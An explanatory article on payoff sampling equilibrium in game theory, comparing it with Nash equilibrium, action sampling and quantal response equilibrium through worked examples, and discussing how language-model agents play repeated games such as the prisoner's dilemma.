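# Sampling equilibrium and the play of language-model agents in repeated games

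## Nash equilibrium, repeated games and language-model players

Sampling equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Osborne and Rubinstein introduced it in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998) to describe people who know which actions they can take but may not know how those actions lead to results. For example, a newcomer to a town might drive each route to work once and then keep to the fastest, even if a baseball game had jammed the best route on the day she tried it. The version relevant here is payoff sampling equilibrium, written S(k), where k is the number of times each player tries every action before adopting the one with the highest average payoff.

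Most of game theory starts from Nash equilibrium, in which every player knows how the others behave and replies as well as she can. It often gives different predictions from sampling equilibrium for the same game. Researchers now also have large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games, often for many rounds in a row. Whether sampling equilibrium describes their choices is an open question, and answering it requires some basic game theory and some knowledge of how a language model chooses a move.

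### Games, dominated actions and Nash equilibrium

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Numbers called payoffs represent these preferences, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Players choose simultaneously, meaning that no player sees another's choice before making her own. A game with two players and a few actions can be written as a table called a payoff matrix.

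The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay quiet, each spends one year in prison. If only one informs, she goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Game theorists usually call staying quiet "cooperating" and informing "defecting". Osborne's payoffs for the game are below, with the row player's number first in each cell.

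| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore the row player's best response to either action. An action strictly dominates another if its payoff is higher whatever the opponents do, so cooperation is strictly dominated here. An action weakly dominates another if its payoff is never lower, whatever the opponents do, and is higher for at least one combination of their actions.

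A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. A strictly dominated action is never a best response, so no player uses one in equilibrium. Because cooperation is strictly dominated in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Osborne uses experience to explain why we might expect real players to reach a Nash equilibrium. In his account, players from a large population meet at random, so each plays the game many times against ever-changing opponents. A player learns how a typical opponent behaves, but never gets to know a particular one and has no reason to think that her choice today will affect anyone's choice tomorrow. A Nash equilibrium is a steady state of such a population. It assumes that each player chooses the best action given her beliefs about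 the others, and that those beliefs are correct. The theory doesn't explain how the population reaches this state, so we can't use it to work out whether 10 plays are enough or 1,000.

People do not follow the prediction very closely. Osborne describes an experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which 78% of subjects defected in the last 10 of 20 rounds against changing opponents, and earlier low-stakes experiments in which the figure ranged from 50 to 94%. He regards the evidence as inconclusive, because subjects who cooperate may care how much money the other person gets or may not yet have enough experience. If some people do cooperate systematically in a true prisoner's dilemma, however, mistaken beliefs cannot be the reason, because defecting is best whatever a player believes. The assumption that players choose their best action must then be wrong, and Osborne and Rubinstein replace that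 assumption.

### Matching pennies and mixed strategies

Some games, such as matching pennies, have no steady state in which each player always takes the same action. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and pays player 2 a dollar if they differ.

| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Head** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tail** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

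In every cell, one player would rather have chosen the other side, so no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. Allowing players to randomise solves this problem. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action.

Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, finds the equilibrium of Matching Pennies as follows. Let q be the probability that player 2 shows Head. Player 1 then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from Head and 1 − 2q from Tail. She does strictly better with Head if q is above one half and with Tail if q is below it, so she is willing to mix only when q is exactly one half. The same argument applies to player 2, so in the only Nash equilibrium each player shows each side half the time. This can mean that every individual tosses a coin, or that half the population always shows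 Head and the other half always shows Tail, because a randomly drawn opponent shows Head with probability one half in both cases.

In a mixed equilibrium like this one, changing only player 1's payoffs changes player 2's probabilities while player 1's stay the same, which helps to tell theories apart. Suppose player 1 now wins 3 when both coins show Head, with all other payoffs unchanged. If player 2 shows Head with probability q, player 1's expected payoff from Head becomes 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, which equals her payoff from Tail, 1 − 2q, when q is one third. Player 2 therefore shows Head less often. Player 1 still shows Head half the time, because her probabilities have to keep player 2 indifferent and player 2's payoffs are the same. Most people would guess that player 1 shows Head more often once Head pays her more. If she does, game theorists call it an own-payoff effect, because her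 choices change when only her own payoffs change, in a game where Nash equilibrium predicts no change.

When players compare average payoffs, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If the reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 2 to 3 and the payoff for defecting alone rises from 3 to 4, every player still ranks the outcomes as before. But a player who was indifferent between mutual cooperation and an even gamble between defecting alone and mutual defection now prefers mutual cooperation, since 3 is more than 2.5, the average of 4 and 1. Payoff sizes also matter in S(k) when k is greater than one, because players then compare average payoffs.

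### When the same players meet again

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, called the stage game, round after round, and each can react to what the other did earlier. A strategy therefore specifies an action after every possible history. The predictions of Nash equilibrium depend heavily on whether the players know when the game will end.

Suppose two players know that the prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. Both defect in round ten because their choices cannot affect any later round. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten regardless, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* treats payoffs from earlier rounds as constants added to every cell of the matrix, so they do not change which action is better.

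The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the argument for defecting throughout requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. If player 1 thinks there is even a slight chance that player 2 won't defect throughout, it can be rational for player 1 to cooperate for much of the game. Each player must also keep expecting rational play from an opponent who, contrary to the theory, has just cooperated eight times in a row. In practice, people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

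If the game instead continues after each round with probability δ (delta), there is no known last round, so backward induction cannot start. Mathematically, δ works in the same way as a discount factor, a number that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one, so a high δ can also mean a patient player. Under the strategy known as grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. If both players use it, each gets 2 in every round, for a total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 once and at most 1 in every later round, for a total of at most 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which uses the payoffs in the table above, shows that cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. This condition is mild, because a game that continues with probability one half lasts only two rounds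 on average.

Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, forms an equilibrium with itself at the same threshold. Defecting in every round also forms an equilibrium with itself, at any δ. Folk theorems generalise these results. If the players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs in which both get more than 1, the payoff from mutual defection, is the outcome of some equilibrium. Nash equilibrium therefore rules out much less in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma than in a single play. Two players who cooperate for fifty rounds with no end in sight may be playing a Nash equilibrium, so their cooperation is no reason to look for another theory.

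### How a language model plays

A language model reads and writes text, so someone has to put the game into words and turn the model's reply into a move. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) wrote out the payoff matrix as a set of rules and called the two options F and J to avoid loaded words such as "cooperate". They gave the rules to two models and asked each which option it chose. They then added both answers and both scores to each prompt and sent the prompts back for the next round, for ten rounds in all. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but the procedure works with any model.

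In many experiments, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Akata and colleagues normally allowed only a one-token answer, but in one variation they had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and it coordinated better. When replies are longer, a program has to find the chosen action in them, and the experimenter needs a rule for replies that name no action or more than one.

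A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes by choosing one token after another. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. With temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that F scores one point more than J and that every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the model answers F about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At zero, the setting Akata and colleagues used, the software takes the token with the highest score.

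None of this is a mixed strategy in the sense of matching pennies. A model that answers F 73% of the time may just favour that letter. At temperature zero, the same prompt should always produce the same answer, apart from small numerical irregularities in the hardware, so any other variation has to come from changes in the prompt, such as a growing history. If the model reasons before answering, the software samples the reasoning tokens too, so chance can affect the argument early on and leave the final choice almost certain.

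In sampling equilibrium, "sampling" means trying out actions to see their payoffs. This is unrelated to token sampling, in which a language model draws tokens at random. A model can sample many tokens without ever trying out actions to learn their payoffs.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during play. The model learns about its opponent only from the history in the prompt, a process called in-context learning, and it loses that knowledge when a new match starts with an empty history. Osborne's account of players who build up experience against many opponents therefore fits LLMs poorly, although their training text probably includes a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma. In a ten-round match, an LLM also faces the same opponent throughout, so the right benchmark is the equilibrium of the whole repeated game.

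### What would count as evidence for sampling

LLMs and sampling equilibrium can both depart from Nash equilibrium without sampling equilibrium explaining how LLMs play, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose a share c of the population cooperates and a newcomer tries each action once. Cooperating looks better to her only if she meets a cooperator when she cooperates (payoff 2) and a defector when she defects (payoff 1). The chance of this is c(1 − c), which is smaller than c unless c is zero. So nobody cooperates in an S(1) equilibrium, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove the same for strictly dominated actions in all two-action games. An LLM that cooperates in a single play with nothing at stake afterwards therefore departs from both Nash equilibrium and S(1). Sampling each action more times can allow some cooperation for some payoffs, but the theory must then predict how much.

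A different explanation may fit just as well. In one of Osborne's exercises, each player adds to her own payoff some fraction of the other player's. With the payoffs above, if that fraction exceeds one half, cooperating is the better action whatever the opponent does. A model whose training has made it considerate could therefore cooperate every time and be at a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by its own preferences, without having tried out any actions.

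The size of a departure from Nash equilibrium matters as much as its direction. In Osborne and Rubinstein's first example, action *a* pays 2 against *a* and 4 against *b*, while action *b* pays 3 against *a* and 1 against *b*. The expected payoffs of the two actions are equal when players choose *a* 75% of the time, which is the symmetric Nash equilibrium. In the S(1) equilibrium, they choose *a* about 62% of the time. An agent that chose *a* 50% of the time would depart from the Nash prediction in the same direction as S(1), but it could be ignoring the payoffs and choosing at random. The results would favour sampling over noise only if the agent's frequency of *a* were close to 62% and predictions with the same k were similarly accurate in other games.

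Even a good numerical match would not show that LLM agents choose by the procedure the theory describes. Osborne and Rubinstein had in mind players who have poor information or who miss the connection between their own action, the opponent's action and the result. An LLM usually has the full payoff matrix in its prompt, and a capable one can work out a best response directly. Osborne and Rubinstein do allow for "virtual experimentation", in which a player tries out actions in her mind, and an LLM could conceivably do something similar in a reasoning stage. But the theory would describe the agent only if the agent evaluated each action against a separate, independent draw of what the opponent might do. No published study appears to have fitted payoff sampling equilibrium to LLM choices, so for now the case rests on indirect evidence about what these agents choose and how.

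## Payoff sampling equilibrium, defined and worked through

In S(1), the simplest payoff sampling equilibrium, players try each action once, and the mix of actions they then adopt matches the mix they met during the trials. Osborne and Rubinstein define it first for symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same finite set of actions and the same payoff function. They write u(a, b) for the payoff to a player who chooses a when her opponent chooses b. The distribution α assigns a probability to each action, and α(b) is the chance of meeting an opponent who plays b.

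### The procedure and the equilibrium condition

A player who tries action a receives u(a, b) with probability α(b). She tries each of her other actions once, each time against a new opponent from the same population. She then adopts the action that gave the highest payoff, choosing uniformly at random if several tie.

The probability that action a wins this contest is w(a, α). It includes every case in which a is the only winner, half of the cases in which a ties with one other action, a third of those in which it ties with two, and so on. An S(1) equilibrium is a distribution α for which

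w(a, α) = α(a) for every action a.

The left side is the share of players who choose a after their trials. The right side is the share of opponents who played a during those trials. Such a distribution is called a fixed point because the procedure leaves it unchanged.

Osborne and Rubinstein's first example shows how this works. Its equilibrium share is about 62%. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

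| | Opponent plays *a* | Opponent plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 2 | 4 |
| ***b*** | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the share of the population that plays *a*. If a player meets a *b*-player when she tries *a*, she gets 4, more than *b* can give her. If she meets an *a*-player instead, she gets 2, which still beats the 1 she would get from *b* against a *b*-player. So *a* loses only if she meets an *a*-player on both trials, which happens with probability p². The equilibrium condition is p = 1 − p², so p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

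A population of sampling players could not stay at the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where p is 0.75 and both actions have the same average payoff. Newcomers would adopt *a* with probability 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, and the share of *a* would fall. At the sampling equilibrium, the average payoff is about 2.76 for *a* and 2.24 for *b*, yet 38% of players choose *b* because it happened to do better when they tried it.

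Every symmetric game has at least one S(1) equilibrium. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous function from a line segment, a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent to itself maps at least one point to itself. The possible distributions over a finite set of actions form such a set, and the function that turns each α into the corresponding winning probabilities is continuous. In the two-action example, the winning probability of *a* falls continuously from 1 when p is 0 to 0 when p is 1, so it must equal p somewhere in between.

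The theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose that *a* pays 4 against *a* and 1 against *b*, while *b* pays 3 against *a* and 2 against *b*. Action *a* then wins whenever its own trial meets an *a*-player and loses otherwise, so it wins with probability p, the share of players choosing *a*. Every distribution is therefore an S(1) equilibrium, and the theory does not predict how often people will choose *a*. Nash equilibrium is more specific here, with only three symmetric equilibria: everyone plays *a*, everyone plays *b*, or everyone plays each action with probability one half.

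Everyone choosing the same action is an S(1) equilibrium exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who switched would do worse. If switching would leave a player's payoff unchanged, the two actions tie when she tries them, and she sometimes adopts the other one.

### Real trials and imagined ones

Osborne and Rubinstein give two interpretations of the model. In the first, pairs of people from a large population occasionally meet to play the game, and newcomers actually try each action before choosing one, like the newcomer choosing a route to work. In equilibrium, newcomers choose each action as often as the existing population does, so their arrival leaves these frequencies unchanged. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, models the population change explicitly as a process whose rest points are the S(1) equilibria.

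A newcomer who knows which actions she can take doesn't need to know the payoff matrix, the number of other players or even that she is playing a game. Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi (2015), in *Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games*, compare her problem to a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing them. She could also ask other people how their choices turned out, but she wouldn't learn about actions that no one uses.

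The second interpretation is virtual experimentation, in which the trials take place in the player's mind. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of someone deciding whether to be tough or soft in a negotiation. Her experience of similar situations may have taught her to associate toughness with victory and softness with defeat, or the reverse. She might also draw on things she learned at school or saw other people do. Her associations can vary at random, but the model requires them to be accurate on average. If being tough leads to victory 30% of the time against actual opponents, she must associate it with victory with probability 30%.

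Osborne and Rubinstein compare this requirement to the assumption in Nash equilibrium that players have correct beliefs about each other. The requirement is easier to defend for real trials than for imagined ones, because real opponents automatically produce each payoff with the right frequency, while a player whose experience comes from a different game or a different group of people may imagine the wrong frequencies. A language model that has to choose before the first round can only imagine its trials, so it matters a great deal whether its training gives it accurate expectations about opponents.

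Most later work uses some version of the trial procedure without settling which interpretation is right. Economists have applied it to market entry, ultimatum bargaining, trust and contributions to public goods, according to the literature survey in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020).

### A separate draw for each action

Under both interpretations, the player judges each action on its own independent draw of the opponent's behaviour. This is the main difference from Nash equilibrium, in which a player forms one belief about her opponent and evaluates all her actions against it. A sampling player compares her payoff from *a* against one draw with her payoff from *b* against another, without considering what *b* would have earned against the first draw.

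Under the simplest form of action sampling, each player in the first example would look at one opponent's action and choose the best response to it, playing *a* after seeing *b* and *b* after seeing *a*. The equilibrium condition would be p = 1 − p, so half of the players would play *a* instead of 62%. Unlike payoff sampling, action sampling requires a player to understand how her action and her opponent's together determine her payoff.

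Separate draws also make it possible for a player to choose a strictly dominated action. She would never prefer one if she compared her actions against the same opponent. But when she tries each action against a different opponent, the dominated action may earn more because the opponent she tried it against happened to play something more favorable to her.

Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a game about exchanging books. Two people have two books each. Each person values her own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3. They decide at the same time how many books to give away, with no promise of anything in return. Someone who gives *a* books and receives *b* has a payoff of 3*b* + 2 − *a*.

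| | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give 0** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Give 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Give 2** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Giving a book away always lowers the giver's payoff by 1, so giving nothing strictly dominates both other actions. In the only Nash equilibrium, nobody gives anything and everyone gets 2.

To find the S(1) equilibria, let α₀, α₁ and α₂ be the shares of people who give no books, one book and two books. Giving nothing can win in three ways:

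- It pays 8, with probability α₂, and nothing can beat it.
- It pays 5, with probability α₁, and wins if neither of the other trials meets a partner who gives two books. The probability of that is (1 − α₂)².
- It pays 2, with probability α₀, and wins only if both of the other trials meet partners who give nothing, with probability α₀².

The equilibrium condition for giving nothing is therefore α₀ = α₂ + α₁(1 − α₂)² + α₀³. The other two actions have similar equations. One solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone gives nothing (α₀ = 1). In the other, about 52% of people give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give two. Sethi confirms that there are no other solutions.

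In the second equilibrium, people give away 0.68 books on average, and each book is worth 2 more to the recipient than to the giver. The average payoff is therefore about 3.36, well above the 2 that everyone gets in the Nash equilibrium. Some players give books away because they once did so and happened to receive more than when they kept their own. They do not need to care about each other to do this.

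Osborne and Rubinstein's result that strictly dominated actions disappear from S(1) in two-action games holds only when there are two players. Sethi gives a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which a defector gets 1, 3 or 5 and a cooperator gets 0, 2 or 4 when none, one or both of the others cooperate, respectively. Universal defection is an S(1) equilibrium, but in another about 28% of players cooperate. A third player makes the payoffs from each action vary more, so a lucky trial of cooperation can more often beat an unlucky trial of defection.

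If a weakly dominates b, then no S(1) equilibrium puts a higher probability on b than on a. For any set of trials in which b wins, swapping the opponents that the player met when she tried a and b gives an equally likely set in which a wins, or at least does as well as b did before. So a wins at least as often as b.

Cárdenas and colleagues provide some evidence on this from people. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 230 students, in groups of five, decided how much to take from a shared resource such as a fishery. Each student chose a level from 1 to 8 in each of ten rounds. Taking more always raised a student's own payoff and lowered everyone else's, so each level strictly dominated the ones below it. The table compares the students' choices with the S(1) equilibrium that the researchers select for its stability. Everyone choosing level 8 is also an S(1) equilibrium and is the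 only Nash equilibrium.

| Level taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S(1) prediction** | 1.5% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 18.5% | 20.1% | 23.8% |
| **Students' choices** | 5.9% | 7.1% | 10.4% | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.8% | 14.7% | 18.9% |

More than 80% of the choices were strictly dominated. The frequencies also rise with each level, as the theory requires, except for a small drop between levels 6 and 7. But any theory in which people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff would predict a similar pattern. The students also may not have followed the procedure, since they had a table of payoffs in front of them and at least half tried no more than six of the eight levels in ten rounds.

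### Listing the same action twice

Adding a copy of an action changes the S(1) equilibrium because each action gets its own trial. Osborne and Rubinstein show this with a game that has several identical copies of one action and a single other action, called *z* here. Each copy pays 4 if the opponent plays *z* and 1 otherwise. Action *z* pays 2 if the opponent also plays *z* and 3 otherwise.

Let p be the probability of *z* and m the number of copies. Action *z* pays 2 or 3, so it beats a copy that pays 1 and loses to a copy that pays 4. It wins only if none of the m copies is tried against a *z*-player, which gives the condition p = (1 − p)ᵐ. The solution is one half with one copy, about 38% with two, and about 17% with ten, and it approaches zero as m grows.

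Each copy gives the player another chance of a lucky trial, and one is enough to beat *z*. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, *z* has a probability of one half however many copies there are, because the players compare expected payoffs and the copies all have the same one. A researcher could easily test this by offering the same option under two different names and seeing whether people, or language models, choose it more often in total. A positive result would not establish sampling on its own, since someone who picked a name at random would also favour the option with two names.

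### Payoff order and added constants

An S(1) player only needs to know which of her trial payoffs was the highest. Any change that keeps all of a player's payoffs in the same order therefore leaves the S(1) equilibria unchanged, although it can change a mixed Nash equilibrium substantially.

In one version of matching pennies, player 1 wins 3 if both coins show Head, and the other payoffs are 1 or −1 as usual. The players have different payoffs, so the definition needs a separate distribution for each. Each player's distribution must be the one that results when that player samples against the other's. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show Head.

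Player 1's trial of Head pays 3 with probability q, which beats either payoff from Tail. Otherwise it pays −1, which ties with Tail if the trial of Tail also pays −1. Player 1 therefore chooses Head with probability q + q(1 − q)/2, and player 2 chooses Head with probability 1 − p. Setting these equal to p and q respectively gives p ≈ 0.56 and q ≈ 0.44. In Nash equilibrium, p = 1/2 and q = 1/3, so player 1 shows an own-payoff effect under sampling but not under Nash equilibrium.

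If the prize rises from 3 to 300, the order of the payoffs doesn't change, so the S(1) equilibrium doesn't either. In the Nash equilibrium, however, player 2 would show Head less than 1% of the time. The S(1) equilibrium also stays the same if the prize falls to 1.01, but at exactly 1 it changes abruptly, and both players choose each action half the time. Real players are unlikely to treat a prize of 300 like a prize of 1.01, so S(1) is probably inaccurate for games with very uneven payoffs.

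The two theories also respond differently when we add a constant to both of a player's payoffs against one of the opponent's actions. Suppose we add 3 to both payoffs against *b* in the first example, so that *a* pays 2 or 7 and *b* pays 3 or 4. The Nash equilibrium stays at 75% because the difference between the two actions is unchanged, whatever the opponent does. But *a* now does better only if its own trial meets a *b*-player, so the S(1) share of *a* falls from 62% to 50%. A Nash player ignores the extra 3 because she would get it with either action, while a sampling player may credit it to whichever action she was trying when her opponent played *b*.

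*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) reports an experiment with six pairs of games in which player 1 chose up or down and player 2 chose left or right. The second game in each pair was the first with a constant added to player 1's payoffs when player 2 chose right, and to player 2's payoffs when player 1 chose up. Students played each game for 200 rounds against changing opponents. Nash equilibrium predicts the same play in both games of a pair. Payoff sampling with six trials per action, the number that best fitted the data, predicts different play in every pair.

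The constant did seem to affect play in some pairs, but not always as sampling predicts. In one pair, the share of up rose from 22% to 25% and the share of left from 53% to 59%, close to the predicted changes. In the pair with the most extreme Nash equilibrium, up rose from 8% to 14% and left fell from 69% to 56%, while sampling predicted a small move in the opposite direction for both. Besides changing the players' trial payoffs, the constants gave them some scope to cooperate, whereas in the first game of each pair one player's gain was always the other's loss. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, acknowledged computational errors in the original paper, so its predictions need some caution.

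### More trials

In an S(k) equilibrium, players can compare total payoffs over the k trials of each action, since totals and averages rank the actions the same way. Each trial is against a new, independently drawn opponent. The equilibrium condition is the same as before, except that w(a, α) is now the probability that a has the highest total. An equilibrium still exists by Brouwer's theorem, and a dominated action still can't be more common than one that dominates it.

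With two trials of each action, the equilibrium share of *a* in the first example is about 64%. Changing the payoff of 4 to 100 raises the share to about 68%, even though the order of the payoffs stays the same and S(1) gives 62% in both cases.

Osborne and Rubinstein do not calculate the equilibrium for larger values of k in this example, but the payoffs make it fairly easy. Compared with meeting a *b*-player, meeting an *a*-player lowers a player's total from *a* by 2, or raises her total from *b* by 2. *a* wins if fewer than three quarters of the opponents in all 2k trials were *a*-players, and ties if the share was exactly three quarters. The equilibrium shares are as follows.

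| Trials of each action (k) | Share choosing *a* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 6 | 68% |
| 100 | 73% |
| Nash equilibrium | 75% |

Sampling equilibrium thus approaches Nash equilibrium slowly in this game. Near the Nash equilibrium, the two actions have almost the same expected payoff. A player who has tried each action 100 times will usually estimate both payoffs well, but a small amount of luck can still determine which action looks better.

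Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if a sequence of S(k) equilibria converges as k grows, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the law of large numbers. If one action had a lower expected payoff than another in the limit, its chance of coming out ahead over many trials would shrink to zero, and so would the share of players choosing it. In a symmetric game with only one symmetric Nash equilibrium, S(k) must therefore converge to it.

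Some Nash equilibria, however, are not the limit of any sequence of S(k) equilibria. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a game with a safe action T, whose payoff is always 1, and two risky actions, M and B.

| | Opponent plays T | Opponent plays M | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **M** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Any distribution in which M and B are equally likely is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, since all three actions then have an expected payoff of 1. In one of these equilibria, everyone plays T. In a sampling equilibrium with many trials, however, the average payoffs from M and B are each above 1 about half the time and below 1 about half the time, independently of each other. A player chooses T only when both averages are below 1, which happens about a quarter of the time. As k grows, the S(k) equilibria approach a quarter for T and three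 eighths each for M and B. Players choose M and B more often than T because their payoffs vary, so either average can exceed 1.

More trials can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose both actions give a payoff of 0 if the opponent plays the first action. If the opponent plays the second, the first action gives 2 and the second gives 1. The first action weakly dominates the second, and in S(1) about 59% of players choose it, for an average payoff of about 0.66. As k grows, almost everyone learns that the first action is better and chooses it, so the average payoff falls toward zero.

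The number of trials people make, k, is a free parameter, so researchers usually have to estimate it from the data they want to explain. Selten and colleagues report that the best estimates ranged from one to six across four analyses of simple two-action games. A theory that needs a new k for each game loses much of its predictive power. Cárdenas and colleagues avoided this problem in the shared resource game by fixing k at one.

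### Games in which sampling agrees with Nash equilibrium

Sampling can lead to the same behaviour as Nash equilibrium. In Bertrand competition, a standard model of a price war, two sellers with no costs each set a price, and customers buy from the cheaper one. If the prices are the same, the sellers split the customers. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, the only Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the lowest available price, and this is also the only S(1) equilibrium.

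Suppose there is one unit to sell and the possible prices are 50, 60 and 70 cents. A seller who tries 70 earns nothing unless her rival also charges 70, in which case she earns 35 cents on average. A seller who tries 50 always earns at least 25 cents. So a seller can adopt 70 only if her trial of 70 meets a rival who charges 70. Even then she sometimes rejects it, because her trial of 60 may also meet such a rival and earn 60 cents. If anyone charges 70, the share of sellers who adopt it is therefore smaller than the share who charge it. These shares must be equal in equilibrium, so nobody charges 70. The same argument then rules out 60. It works for any number of prices, provided that undercutting a rival by one step always earns more than matching her price.

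Osborne and Rubinstein find the same agreement in Hotelling's location game, in which two competitors choose positions on a line and each customer goes to the nearer one. With five customers at five evenly spaced positions, a competitor at one end gets at most 2.5 customers and a competitor in the middle gets at least 2.5, so an end can tie with the middle but never beat it. These ties are too rare to keep the ends in use in equilibrium, and once the ends are ruled out, the next positions inwards are ruled out in the same way. Both competitors therefore choose the middle, as in the Nash equilibrium.

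In both games, the inferior actions can look best only in rare trials. In the book exchange, by contrast, a player gains 3 from receiving a book and loses only 1 from giving one away, so luck in meeting generous partners can easily outweigh the loss from a bad choice. If receiving a book were worth less than one half, keeping both books would always look best and nobody would give any away. Dominated actions are therefore most likely to survive in games where a player's payoff depends much more on what others do than on what she does.

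In some games, sampling gives a more precise prediction than Nash equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a seller with an item that is worth 4 to a buyer and nothing to the seller. The seller names a price and the buyer names the most she will pay, each choosing 1, 2 or 3. They trade at the seller's price if it is no higher than the buyer's limit. There is a Nash equilibrium at each of the three prices, but the only S(1) equilibrium is at 3. A low limit never gets the buyer a better price and sometimes prevents a trade, so low limits disappear, and the seller then has no reason to ask for less than 3.

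## How payoff sampling differs from action sampling and quantal response

In a payoff sampling equilibrium, many players choose an action that isn't their best because they judge each action from a few trials, which may be lucky or unlucky. Economists have other explanations for the same behaviour. In action sampling, players respond to a small sample of their opponents' actions. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players know how their opponents behave on average but respond with some randomness. The three theories give almost the same predictions for many games, so it can be hard to tell from someone's choices which one applies.

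### Action sampling

A player who uses action sampling observes a few of her opponents' actions, assumes that the whole population behaves like the sample, and chooses the best response to it. Osborne and Rubinstein used this procedure in *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting* (2003), five years after they introduced payoff sampling. Economists often call the 2003 version "sampling equilibrium", which makes the names easy to confuse, but Selten and Chmura call it action sampling. They used a sample of seven observations because a famous psychology paper had estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items.

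In Osborne and Rubinstein's first example, *a* is the better action whenever fewer than three quarters of opponents choose it. A player who observes seven opponents therefore chooses *a* unless six or seven of them chose *a*. If p is the share of the population playing *a*, the equilibrium condition is

p = 1 − 7p⁶(1 − p) − p⁷,

and the solution is about 69%, very close to the 68% for payoff sampling with six trials of each action.

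Action sampling requires more information than payoff sampling. As Selten and Chmura point out, a player who uses action sampling has to know her own payoff matrix and see what her opponents chose. An LLM that has the payoff matrix and the history of play in its prompt could use either procedure.

Action sampling also rules out strictly dominated actions, which are not a best response to any sample. This holds however a player forms her belief from the sample, as long as she best-responds to that belief. She might, for example, treat the sample more cautiously by combining it with her prior belief. Salant and Cherry (2020) developed a general framework for such inferences, and Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, notes that action sampling is a special case of it.

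### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced QRE in 1995. Players in this theory have correct beliefs about how often their opponents choose each action, including how often they make mistakes, but they make mistakes themselves. The most common version is logit QRE. In a symmetric game, with u(a, α) now standing for the expected payoff of action a against the distribution α, it requires

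α(a) = exp(λu(a, α)) / Σ exp(λu(b, α)) for every action a,

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly players respond to differences in expected payoff. If λ is zero, they choose every action equally often. As λ grows, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the first example, the expected payoff is 4 − 2p for *a* and 1 + 2p for *b*, so the odds of choosing *a* over *b* are exp(λ(3 − 4p)) to 1. With λ equal to 3, the equilibrium share of *a* is about 69%, the same as for action sampling with seven observations.

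The formula has the same form as the one that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, with λ in place of 1/T. But a token's score isn't the expected payoff of an action, so a model that samples its answer at temperature 1 isn't necessarily playing a QRE.

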